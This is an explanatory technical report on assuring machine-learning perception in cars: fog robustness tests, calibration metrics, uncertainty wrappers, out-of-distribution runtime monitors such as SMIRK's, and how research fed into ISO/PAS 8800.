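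One picture per combination would also be very weak evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the detector finds stop signs at least 95% of the time in one combination, developers would need 59 independent pictures without a miss, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Covering all 1,728 combinations this way would take about 102,000 test pictures of stop signs alone. Far fewer would be enough if the detector only had to meet its target on average across all combinations, but good results in clear weather could then hide poor ones in fog.

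Hawkins and colleagues had already encountered this problem in AMLAS. Their example has 43 classes of sign and only three other conditions, yet it produces 16,856 combinations. They accept that completeness is impossible for most practical systems, so they say developers should identify which combinations are missing and explain why the gaps are acceptable.

One way to make the task manageable is to cover every pair of conditions, such as heavy rain with a damaged sign, because there are only 183 pairs for each class and one picture can cover several. But pairs would leave out some of the situations that worry experts most. For the verification data in the BSI guide, experts choose combinations that are difficult for human drivers or have caused earlier autonomous systems to fail, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light, which combines three conditions. Choosing tests this way makes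 good use of a limited number of pictures, but the result depends on what the experts think of.

### Verification in fog

Fog is particularly difficult for the camera in Hawkins's example. The verification team wants to show that the detector recognizes stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. It uses a method that Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *DeepCert*, which blends every pixel in a picture with a uniform fog colour:

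new pixel = (1 − *ε*) × original pixel + *ε* × fog colour

The haze level *ε* runs from 0, where the picture is unchanged, to 1, where only the fog colour remains. For each picture, the software searches for the lowest level at which the network makes a mistake, halving the range at each step. This search tests only some levels, so it could miss an error at a lower one. A slower mathematical version can prove that no lower level causes an error. In a trial with two small networks and 30 pictures, both versions gave the same results.

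Hawkins reports that the chosen detector maintains an mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. This level is a property of the altered picture, and the equivalent amount of real fog depends on how far away the sign is. In uniform fog, a standard approximation is:

*ε* = 1 − e^(−3*d*/*V*)

Here *d* is the distance to the sign and *V* is the visibility, the distance at which contrast falls to about 5%. A haze level of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres for a sign 80 metres away, but only about 90 metres for a sign 20 metres away. If visibility were 100 metres, the haze level for a sign 80 metres away would be about 0.91, far beyond the level at which Hawkins reports success. The result therefore supports detection at the required 80 metres only in fairly light fog. Hawkins gives no measurement of how well human drivers see signs at the same haze level, so the comparison with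 a competent driver remains unproven.

A network's score on a single class can make it look more robust than it is. In *DeepCert*, Paterson and colleagues trained networks to distinguish seven German speed-limit signs. Their two best networks defaulted to one of the seven even when the picture was a single block of fog colour with no sign in it, so they seemed almost unaffected by haze when they classified that sign.

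The best network also depended on the amount of haze. Model 3A was the most accurate on clear pictures, at 98.8% against 98.4% for Model 3B, but Model 3B did better once haze exceeded about 0.7. Hawkins calls his chosen detector Model 3b, but does not say whether it is related to the earlier Model 3B, which only classified small pictures of single signs. That is easier than finding a sign in a street scene.

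Hawkins suggests that if verification shows fog is too difficult for the detector, the developers could renegotiate its requirements so that the system operates only up to a certain level of fog. The car would then need a reliable way to tell when the fog exceeded that level.

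## How do the standards treat a model's uncertainty?

A car might use its detector's confidence scores to recognize fog that is too thick for the detector, if the scores fell whenever the detector became less reliable, but neural networks do not guarantee this. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, warn that the probability a network assigns to an output may not match the probability that the output is correct. Subclause 9.5.2 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers deriving safety requirements "to manage uncertainty", and "uncertainty" has three meanings in this field.

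### Randomness, ignorance and doubt about the argument

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world. Werling and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who unexpectedly appears in the lane, an event that more data will not make less likely. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data can reduce it. For instance, a car needs the diameter of its wheels to measure its speed. It has only an inexact estimate when it starts, but the estimate improves as it drives.

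Werling and colleagues consider the distinction useful but not crucial, because probability theory can handle both. In their example, three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. To allow for limited data, and so avoid concluding that the first sensor never fails, they add one to the number of misses and two to the number of encounters, which gives miss rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. A system that needs two of the three sensors to detect a pedestrian would miss about two pedestrians in a million at the raw rates and 11 in a million at the adjusted rates.

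Burton and Herd focus mainly on a third kind, "assurance uncertainty", or doubt about whether the safety argument itself is complete and valid. Even if the calculation for the three sensors were flawless, its result could still be misleading if the 1,000 encounters were unlike those the car will meet.

### Burton and Herd's scale

Burton and Herd describe assurance uncertainty as a lack of knowledge about the difference between a model's estimated failure rate, which comes from samples, and its actual failure rate on the road. To grade it, they borrow four levels from the economist Sheila Dow. The examples here apply them to a claim that a detector misses no more than 2% of pedestrians:

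| Level | What is in doubt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outcome, because the world is random | The number of misses varies from one test to the next |
| 2 | The measurement | A rate of 2% in 500 pictures could really be 3% |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | The pictures show hardly anyone in a wheelchair |
| 4 | Whether anyone understands the underlying structure | Nobody can fully describe what a pedestrian may look like |

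The uncertainty at each level can be mild, with enough information for a precise judgement such as a probability; severe, with enough for only a partial or subjective judgement; or so great that it amounts to ignorance. Burton and Herd would place high confidence in an argument only if its uncertainty were mild at all four levels. Collecting another 10,000 pictures of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty at level 2 but not at levels 3 and 4.

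Burton and Herd apply the scale to a network that recognizes pedestrians. The claim that developers have defined the input space well enough is graded as having severe uncertainty and possibly ignorance at level 4, because people can define "pedestrian" only in qualitative terms. Burton and Herd suggest requiring the network to detect all obstacles, human or not, restricting where the car may drive, and continuing to collect evidence after release. The scale helps find the weak points of an argument, but the grades are matters of judgement, and the pedestrian example is an illustration, not a trial on a real safety case.

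Subclause 9.5.2 of ISO/PAS 8800 is titled "Derivation of refined AI safety requirements to manage uncertainty". Burton and Herd, writing while Burton was leading the standard's development, describe a similar step in which developers break down a broad requirement, such as locating objects to within 20 centimetres, into measurable properties such as robustness and prediction certainty. Each property then needs a metric and a threshold, which subclause 9.5.5 covers. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving these requirements from several inputs, including the definition of the input space, the AI safety properties and any insufficiencies found during operation. Including insufficiencies found during operation lets developers address what they did not know at the start.

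### Calibration error

Prediction certainty is the property developers can measure most directly. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the detections it scores at 0.8 should be correct.

Calibration matters because the rest of the car acts on the model's scores. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) shows that if designers would accept nine false alarms to avoid one missed pedestrian, the best rule is to keep every detection with at least a 1 in 10 chance of being real. In general, the cut-off is 1/(1 + *λ*), where *λ* is the number of false alarms the designers would accept to avoid one miss. If a score of 0.1 really means a 30% chance, the car will fail to brake for people it should have braked for.

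The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Developers sort the detections into *M* bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its detections that are correct:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of detections in bin *m*, and *N* is the total. An invented detector with 1,000 detections might give these results:

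| Confidence | Detections | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

ECE = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.08

The detector's confidence exceeds its accuracy in every bin, by 8 percentage points on average. Expected calibration error (ECE) does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, although overconfidence is usually more dangerous.

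A detector can have a low ECE without giving useful scores. The detector is right 755 times out of 1,000, so if it gave every detection a confidence of 0.755, its ECE would be zero, but the scores would no longer distinguish a clear view of a pedestrian from a doubtful one. The Brier score penalizes this. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not), so lower is better. The detector in the table scores 0.171, while one with constant confidence would score 0.185. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) splits the Brier score into parts, including one for calibration and another for how well the estimates separate easy cases from hard ones. It also reports how much of the calibration part is due to overconfidence.

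Another weakness of ECE in object detection is that it covers only the objects the detector reports, so a pedestrian the detector misses does not affect it. Lowering the confidence cut-off for reported objects can also reduce ECE without improving the detections that the car uses. If the detector in the table also reported 9,000 candidates with a confidence of 0.01, and 1% of them were real, its ECE would fall from 0.08 to 0.008. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) credits Kuzucu and colleagues (2024) with identifying both problems in the usual way of evaluating detectors.

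### Corrections and their cost in a car

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They found that modern image classifiers were more accurate than older, smaller networks but much more overconfident. A simple correction, temperature scaling, worked well. It divides the network's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. Developers choose the constant using labelled examples held out from training.

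For the detector in the table, a temperature of 1.34 would lower a confidence of 0.95 to 0.90, which is the correct value. It would lower 0.80 to 0.74 and 0.60 to 0.58, which are still too high, and the ECE would fall from 0.08 to about 0.03. The correction takes very little computation in a vehicle because it adds only one division to each score. It does not change the order of the scores, so the detector gets no better at finding pedestrians. The same temperature also applies in all weather, whatever the conditions in the examples used to choose it.

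Other methods try to measure the uncertainty that comes from the limits of the network's training. An ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting points, and differences among their outputs indicate uncertainty. Dropout sampling needs only one network. It uses dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units to prevent overfitting. Developers can leave dropout on in use, run the same picture through the network repeatedly, and see how much the answers vary.

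*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that developers can add dropout sampling to an existing network, but that the method is coarse and often underestimates epistemic uncertainty. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found, in experiments on medical images, that the benefit levelled off after about 20 to 30 runs. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. In sequence, twenty dropout runs would have less than 2 milliseconds each, and the networks in an ensemble of four would have about 8. A carmaker could run the networks in parallel, but would need more computing hardware and power. An ensemble also multiplies the training work.

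The extra computation that ensembles require does not reliably improve calibration. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) tested ensembles of networks that assign each pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. On Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes, the accuracy score rose from 71.7 to between 78.1 and 79.4, depending on how the researchers combined the networks. The ensembles improved calibration only modestly compared with methods that correct confidence scores after training. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) compared ensembles of four networks with dropout sampling over ten runs on another driving dataset. Ensembles did best on most measures, but not on calibration.

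### Uncertainty wrappers

Researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IESE developed the "uncertainty wrapper", a separate program that estimates the chance that the network's current output is wrong. It requires no changes to the network. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes the wrapper's two main parts. A quality-impact model estimates how conditions such as rain or darkness affect the error rate, and a scope-compliance model estimates whether the car is still in the conditions for which the developers designed the network.

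The quality-impact model can be a decision tree, which sorts situations into groups by a series of simple questions. For each group, the developers count the network's errors on test data and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate at a chosen level of confidence. If the network makes no errors in 3,000 pictures taken in clear daylight and none in 60 taken in heavy rain at night, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.1% for the first group and about 5% for the second. The wrapper's estimate of the error rate is higher for the second group because there is less evidence.

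A cautious wrapper would treat every output as wrong when the car is outside its intended conditions. If the scope-compliance model estimated a 2% chance that the car had left those conditions, the estimated chance of error in clear daylight would rise from 0.1% to about 2.1%.

These estimates are easier to defend in an assurance argument than a raw confidence score, because an assessor can check the groups, the counts and the calculation. But a tree has sharp boundaries, so the estimate could jump from 0.1% to 5% when a rain sensor's reading changes slightly. The bound is valid only if the test pictures in each group resemble what the car meets in the same conditions, and whether they do is a level 3 question on Burton and Herd's scale. If the developers leave out a condition that matters, such as glare, the tree will mix easy and hard pictures in the same group.

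According to the 2022 study, wrappers were especially helpful compared with ensembles when conditions were not ideal, such as when training data was scarce. That finding comes from a 2021 benchmark by Jöckel and Kläs, who developed the wrapper framework, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

### Confidence in bad weather

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues showed in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that a model that is well calibrated on familiar data may be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar data. They tested several methods on images that they progressively degraded, for example with blur and noise, and both accuracy and calibration declined. Temperature scaling worked well on the original images but much less well on the degraded ones, where ensembles performed best.

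Recent work on driving complicates this picture. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on about 12,400 pictures taken on clear days. They then tested them on pictures from another dataset that showed fog, rain, snow and night. Night was the hardest condition:

| Detector | ECE, clear day | ECE, night | Fall in mean average precision at night |
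|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.014 | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.014 | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.014 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.256 | 50% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.579 | 63% |

The three YOLO detectors were slightly better calibrated at night than by day, yet their precision scores fell by more than half. The smallest, YOLOv8n, missed 55% of the people in the clear pictures and 75% at night. Its confidence scores did not reflect these misses, because they covered only the objects it reported.

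The comparison between detector families is less certain. Many low-confidence candidates could lower a detector's ECE, as in the earlier calculation, and DETR performed poorly even in clear weather. The two datasets also come from different countries and cameras, so weather was not the only difference between them.

A method's effect can also depend on the weather. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) tested a method that runs a network on several altered copies of each picture and combines the results. The method gave the best accuracy on both rainy and foggy versions of Cityscapes. It also gave the best calibration in rain, but calibration became notably worse in fog.

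Taylor and colleagues control misses directly by applying conformal risk control to a large YOLO detector. This method uses labelled calibration pictures to set the detector's cut-off so that the expected share of missed objects stays within a chosen limit, here 20%. It adds a margin for small samples, so the miss rate measured on the calibration pictures can be at most 19.2% with 99 pictures and 11.1% with nine. The guarantee assumes that the calibration pictures and the new ones come from the same conditions.

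With one cut-off for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Separate cut-offs for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4%, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per picture. At night, on another dataset, a cut-off chosen on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects. Separate cut-offs for night brought the rate back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per picture, which would make the output useless for braking. The car must also be able to detect which conditions it is in, and the camera-based weather estimators in the study could not reliably identify fog.

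### A required method, metric or argument

A standard could require a method, such as an ensemble at ASIL D, much as the tables in ISO 26262 highly recommend redundancy. An assessor could easily check compliance. But no method did best in all of these experiments, and a carmaker might get more safety from a second type of sensor than from the computers needed to run four networks.

A required metric, such as an ECE of no more than 0.05, would leave the choice of method open and make products easier to compare. But all three YOLO detectors would have met that limit at night, as would a detector that gave every object the same confidence. The right target also depends on how the car uses the scores. An emergency brake that reacts only to very confident detections needs good calibration at the top of the scale, whereas a car that slows down for anything above 0.1 needs it near the bottom. *Multivariate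 Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) also observes that the calibration goal in safety-critical applications depends on the assurance case.

ISO/PAS 8800 requires an argument and leaves methods and metrics to informative annexes. It also has a subclause on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, which Burton and Herd recommend combining.

An argument can account for uncertainty that a single score leaves out. In an example from Fraunhofer's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety*, a model has a measured recall of 98%. Allowing for measurement uncertainty gives a conservative estimate of 96%, and allowing for what the developers know about the model's calibration lowers it to about 95%. If the safety requirement were 97%, the model would pass on the measured recall but fail on both estimates.

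But developers can cite a good calibration score without explaining how it contributes to safety. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) acknowledge that it is often unclear how such metrics relate to safety requirements, or how to choose target values. A standard could reduce this problem without setting a pass mark. It could require every developer to report calibration and missed objects together, at the cut-off the car will use and separately for each condition in its operational design domain. An assessor would then see that YOLOv8n missed 75% of people at night despite its excellent ECE.

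## What happens when an input is unlike the training data?

A neural network that detects pedestrians gives an output for every picture, even a picture of something that was never in its training data. Researchers call such a picture an "out-of-distribution" (OOD) input. The output for an OOD input can have high confidence, as Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) note in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*. The usual protection is a runtime monitor, a second program that checks for OOD inputs while the car is driving and triggers a fallback when it finds one.

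### Unfamiliar, out of bounds or just difficult

Being OOD is different from being outside the operational design domain (ODD) or being difficult for the network. SMIRK, an open-source emergency brake that runs only in a simulator, illustrates the difference. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published its code and data with a complete safety argument for its trained component. Its ODD is deliberately narrow: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The researchers trained its detector on three simulated people: a man in casual clothes, a man in a business suit and a woman in business-casual clothes.

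| Situation | Inside the ODD? | Like the training data? | Hard for the detector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car does 90 km/h on a clear road | No | Yes | No |
| A road worker crosses in daylight | Yes | No | No, it missed 0.1% of such pictures |
| The edge of the picture cuts off part of a pedestrian | Yes | Yes | Yes, it missed 22% in the developers' tests |
| Night falls | No | No | Probably |

A monitor that examines only camera images cannot detect that the car is going too fast, but a speedometer can. It also helps little with the pedestrian at the edge of the image, because the training data included such views. It would flag the road worker as unfamiliar, even though the detector recognized him almost every time. Even a monitor that perfectly identified unfamiliar images would therefore reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones.

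### How a monitor scores an input

A monitor uses one of several methods to give each input an anomaly score, then compares the score with a threshold that the developers have chosen. If the score is above the threshold, the car uses a fallback, such as ignoring the camera's output, relying on another sensor, slowing down or alerting the driver.

**Maximum softmax score.** A classifier produces a raw score for each class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The anomaly score is 1 minus the highest probability. If the raw scores for pedestrian, cyclist and car are 6, 2 and 1, the highest probability is 0.98 and the anomaly score is 0.02. If they are 2, 1.5 and 1, the highest probability is 0.51 and the anomaly score is 0.49. The anomaly score takes almost no extra computation. But softmax divides all the probability among the classes the network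 was trained on, so a deer could still get 0.98 for "pedestrian".

**Distance in feature space.** A network converts a picture into a list of numbers, called features, before it gives an answer. Developers can record the features of the training examples in each class and measure how far a new input is from them. The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much each feature normally varies:

distance = √((*x* − *μ*) *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ)

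Here *x* is the new input's list of features, *μ* is the average for the class, and *S* is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Suppose a class has two unrelated features, one averaging 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the other averaging 50 with a standard deviation of 10. An input at (13, 60) has a distance of 3.2, and one at (11, 70) has a distance of 2.2. The second input is further from the average in plain units, but its distance is smaller because it differs mostly on the feature that varies more.

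An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture and then tries to rebuild it. After training on a set of pictures, it should rebuild similar ones well and unfamiliar ones badly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. SMIRK's autoencoder compresses its input by about 97%, and SMIRK rejects any input with an error above 0.004.

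### How many alarms are real?

The usefulness of an alarm depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If *p* is the share of frames that are unfamiliar, *d* the share of those that the monitor detects, and *f* the share of familiar frames that set it off by mistake, then:

share of alarms that are real = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose a camera takes 10 pictures a second, or 36,000 an hour, and one in 1,000 is unfamiliar. A monitor that detects 95% of them gives about 34 real alarms an hour. The number of false alarms depends on *f*:

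| False-alarm rate | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,596 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 360 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 36 | 49% |

If the fallback were to brake, the car would brake needlessly about once a second at the highest of these false-alarm rates and about once every 100 seconds at the lowest. Reducing this to once in 1,000 hours would require a rate of about one false alarm in 36 million frames.

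Developers can reduce false alarms by making the car wait for several alarms in a row before reacting. If errors in successive frames were independent, a 10% per-frame false-alarm rate would produce five consecutive false alarms only about once every three hours. But false alarms can persist from frame to frame, like the stop-sign detector's errors, so the real improvement would be smaller. Waiting for five frames also takes half a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 metres.

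A better solution is to run the monitor less often. SMIRK runs its monitor only when the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision and the camera's detector reports a pedestrian. If 20 of 100 such cases involved an unfamiliar object, a monitor with a 95% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate would give 19 real alarms and eight false ones, so 70% of its alarms would be real.

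Nobody knows *p*, the frequency of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, before release. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that developers who have no OOD data cannot learn anything about this frequency, and that it could take almost any value. The usual benchmark score, AUROC, does not depend on it. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one. It is therefore convenient for comparing monitors, but it does not show how often a car would react to a false alarm.

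### Comparisons between monitors

Henriksson and colleagues tested three monitors on four image classifiers. The simplest used the maximum softmax score. ODIN also slightly alters each picture, in a way meant to affect familiar and unfamiliar inputs differently. OpenMax adjusts the softmax output by comparing the input with the training examples. The classifiers had learned ten classes of small pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, and the unfamiliar inputs were other everyday pictures (from Tiny ImageNet), house numbers and random noise. For two of the classifiers, the false-alarm rates at a 95% detection rate were:

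| Classifier and unfamiliar input | Softmax | ODIN | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, everyday pictures | 57% | 56% | 67% |
| DenseNet-121, house numbers | 13% | 10% | 12% |
| DenseNet-121, noise | 3% | 8% | 10% |
| VGG16, everyday pictures | 60% | 61% | 72% |
| VGG16, house numbers | 31% | 45% | 67% |
| VGG16, noise | 98% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

The simplest method had the lowest false-alarm rate in eight of the 12 combinations of classifier and unfamiliar input. This may be partly because Henriksson and colleagues tuned each method once, not separately for each classifier. With VGG16, ODIN rated noise as more familiar than a real test picture about 94% of the time, although noise ought to be easy to recognize. With another classifier, ODIN's false-alarm rate on the same noise was only 0.5%. A monitor's results therefore apply to one network and one kind of unfamiliar input, and developers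 who replace the network need to test the monitor again.

In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) studied street scenes, using three networks trained on Cityscapes to assign each pixel to one of 19 classes. They used each network's class scores to calculate a Mahalanobis distance for every pixel, and rejected pixels that were too far from the norm for their predicted class. They tested the networks on Cityscapes and three other datasets, with pictures from Germany, Switzerland, the United States and Israel.

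Rejecting more pixels greatly reduced the error among those that remained, even on datasets the networks had not seen. It also reduced coverage, the share of pixels that were not rejected. Henriksson and colleagues used a maximum error of 15% and a minimum coverage of 50% as example limits. A car that met the second limit could still lack a classification for half of its view. Coverage also gives sky and pedestrian pixels equal weight, so a safety requirement would need separate rejection limits for the most important classes.

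In 2026 driving tests, Mahin and colleagues' detectors missed people at night. A monitor that checks the confidence of reported objects cannot catch these misses, because there is no reported object to check. Taylor and colleagues' weather estimators, also tested in 2026, struggled with fog, so even a known departure from the training conditions can be hard to detect from pictures alone.

### SMIRK's monitor and the road worker

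SMIRK's hazard analysis identified two dangers, failing to brake for a pedestrian and braking for something else, which Borg and colleagues call "ghost braking". SMIRK assists a driver, who can still brake if the system does not but can do almost nothing about sudden, needless braking. The monitor is therefore designed to prevent ghost braking, and when it raises an alarm, SMIRK does not brake. A false alarm stops SMIRK from braking for a real person.

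The researchers simulated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with geometric shapes, which stood in for unfamiliar objects. They kept the figures in the three datasets separate. The training data had the three people described earlier and a cylinder. The developers' test data had two new people, a sphere and a cone. The verification data, which a separate team used, had a businesswoman, a child, a road worker, a cube and a pyramid. The results within 80 metres were:

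| Test | False detections | Missed pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' test, detector alone | 444 | 173 |
| Developers' test, with monitor | 13 | 193 |
| Verification, detector alone | 330 | 210 |
| Verification, with monitor | 23 | 2,972 |

The requirements allowed one false detection per 1,000 pictures. The detector alone made about four per 1,000 in the developers' test and two in verification, so it failed both. With the monitor it passed easily, and none of the remaining false detections was of a shape. Most of those in verification were of distant children whom the detector had found but boxed inaccurately.

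But in verification the monitor also increased the number of missed pedestrians 14-fold. It rejected 2,762 pictures of people whom the detector had found, all within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 of these showed the road worker. He did not look like the three people in the training data, so the monitor correctly classed him as unfamiliar, but it should not have rejected the detections.

The verification team still concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. The system was allowed to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and it missed 3.2%. Another requirement limits how often SMIRK may miss a pedestrian in two or more of five consecutive frames. Borg and colleagues set this limit at 1% of sequences in the written requirement but 3% in the table of results. With the monitor, the figure was 2.3%, which meets only the looser limit. Neither requirement sets a separate limit for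 each type of pedestrian, so good results for the businesswoman could offset poor ones for the worker.

In tests of the whole system, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started no more than 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked for a shape. Four of the 25 scenarios involved the road worker, and the researchers repeated each with small random changes. Even if the monitor cancelled braking in one out of 10 encounters with him, eight independent tests would have a 43% chance of showing no failure.

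Borg and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The autoencoder could not reliably tell shapes from people at close range, so they switched the monitor off within 10 metres. When they gave it the whole picture, it could detect nightfall or heavy fog but not the shapes, because the background hid the difference. They therefore gave it only the area around each detected object, which made it better at finding strange objects but removed most of the scene from its input. The simulation also contained only what the researchers had put in it, and its five plain shapes are a poor substitute for the animals, signs and litter on a real country road.

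### Can a general OOD detector be learned?

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that in some settings no method can detect every kind of unfamiliar input. They call a detection problem "learnable" if some algorithm, trained only on familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the best achievable result as its training data grows, whichever permitted kind of unfamiliar input it later receives.

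The longer 2024 paper explains where this fails. One obstacle is overlap, where a familiar and an unfamiliar object can produce the same picture. For example, a camera may be unable to distinguish a pedestrian from a life-size photograph of one on the back of a van. Even without overlap, Fang and colleagues show that, for a common type of network, the problem is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but the number of possible colour pictures at SMIRK's resolution has about 2.6 million digits. A carmaker also cannot work out how much data to collect from a guarantee about what happens as data grows without limit.

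Some results are more encouraging. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable for pictures when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ from the familiar ones in both subject and style. They conclude that developers should design different algorithms for different situations rather than expect one to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several negative results become positive under "non-uniform" learnability, which allows the amount of data needed to vary from case to case. To use this in a safety argument, a developer would still have to know which case applies before claiming to have enough data.

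### Monitors in ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

A monitor is one way to deal with what ISO 21448 calls unknown hazardous scenarios. Borg and colleagues recommended "safety cages", which surround a network with such checks, in a 2018 review, before ISO published the first version of the document. Henriksson and colleagues argued that work under ISO 21448 should lead to a safety requirement for a monitor. SMIRK has such a requirement.

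ISO/PAS 8800 covers architectural measures in Clause 10 and lists architectural and development measures in Annex G, which runs to 15 pages. The annex is informative, so it does not require developers to fit a monitor. If the monitor is a trained model, as SMIRK's autoencoder is, it may also fall under ISO/PAS 8800, because ISO includes AI used as a safety mechanism. Developers would then have to specify the monitor's data, test the monitor and argue that it is safe enough, much as they do for the detector. A simple rule avoids much of this work. SMIRK also has a rule-based program that rejects physically implausible detections, such as a flying pedestrian.

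A monitor that raises too many false alarms to control the brakes can still choose which frames to save for the field data collection that Clause 14 covers. In the earlier calculation with a 10% false-alarm rate, the car could save about 3,600 frames an hour instead of 36,000 and still keep 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Reviewers would then find unfamiliar frames about nine times as often as in a random sample. They would also need some random frames, because the monitor would not save the unfamiliar ones it failed to detect. With both sets of frames, they could begin to estimate how common unfamiliar inputs are, which nobody could know before release.

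### How much of a safety claim can rest on a monitor?

SMIRK's argument relies on its monitor, because the detector alone produced too many false detections. Relying on the monitor is reasonable for the claim that SMIRK does not brake for simple shapes in its simulator. The researchers named the objects, tested with shapes absent from the training data, and chose a fallback that suits a car with an attentive driver. In a car without an attentive driver, nobody would be there to brake for the road worker.

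It is much harder to show that a monitor will recognize every unfamiliar input. Developers can measure its false-alarm rate on ordinary driving, but its detection rate only on unfamiliar inputs they already have. Suppose a detector makes a dangerous error in one out of 1,000 encounters. A monitor that caught 95% of these errors would reduce the rate to one in 20,000. If it caught only half of them on the road, the rate would be one in 2,000, but the test results before release might be the same. An assurance argument can therefore include a numerical reduction in errors only for the kinds of input on which the monitor has been tested. For other inputs, the monitor is extra protection, and the argument has to hold without it.

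## How did research enter the standards, and how long did it take?

Researchers had written about many of the ideas in ISO/PAS 8800, including dataset requirements, calibration and runtime monitors, before ISO started work on the document. Spanfelner and colleagues described the specification problem in 2012. ISO first published requirements for machine-learning components in road vehicles 12 years later, in December 2024.

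### Where the 12 years went

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Spanfelner and colleagues describe the specification problem |
| 2017 | Salay and colleagues publish their detailed analysis of ISO 26262 |
| January 2019 | ISO publishes SOTIF as a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) |
| September 2021 | ISO registers the project for ISO/PAS 8800 |
| June 2022 | ISO publishes SOTIF as an International Standard |
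| December 2024 | ISO publishes ISO/PAS 8800 |
| February 2026 | ISO marks ISO/PAS 8800 for revision |
| October 2026 | ISO registers projects for the first two parts of a new ISO 8800 series |

Drafting took about a quarter of the 12 years between Spanfelner and colleagues' paper and the publication of ISO/PAS 8800. ISO registered the project on 10 September 2021, 39 months before publication. Even if the committee had worked twice as fast, the document would have come out more than ten years after the paper. Salay and colleagues' analysis appeared about seven years before publication, and about four of those years passed before the project began.

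The drafting also ran late. In March 2023, Simkin expected publication by March 2024, but ISO (2024) recorded approval of the committee draft only on 27 March 2024 and publication on 13 December. The project had started more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

SOTIF may explain part of the earlier delay. ISO/PAS 8800 extends SOTIF's concepts, so it would have been hard to write before the first version of SOTIF came out in 2019. But ISO registered the ISO/PAS 8800 project nine months before it published the full SOTIF standard.

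Some ideas had a much shorter lag. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson proposed their four dataset properties five years before ISO/PAS 8800, and Burton published his causal model only two years before it. All these lags end on the day ISO/PAS 8800 was published, so newer ideas always have shorter lags, and the difference doesn't mean that ISO was getting faster.

### The 2026 revision

ISO marked the document for revision on 10 February 2026, 14 months after publishing it. A list of new work from ISO (2026) includes two proposals with the same date for further PAS documents. Part 1 would have covered definitions and concepts, and Part 2 general requirements.

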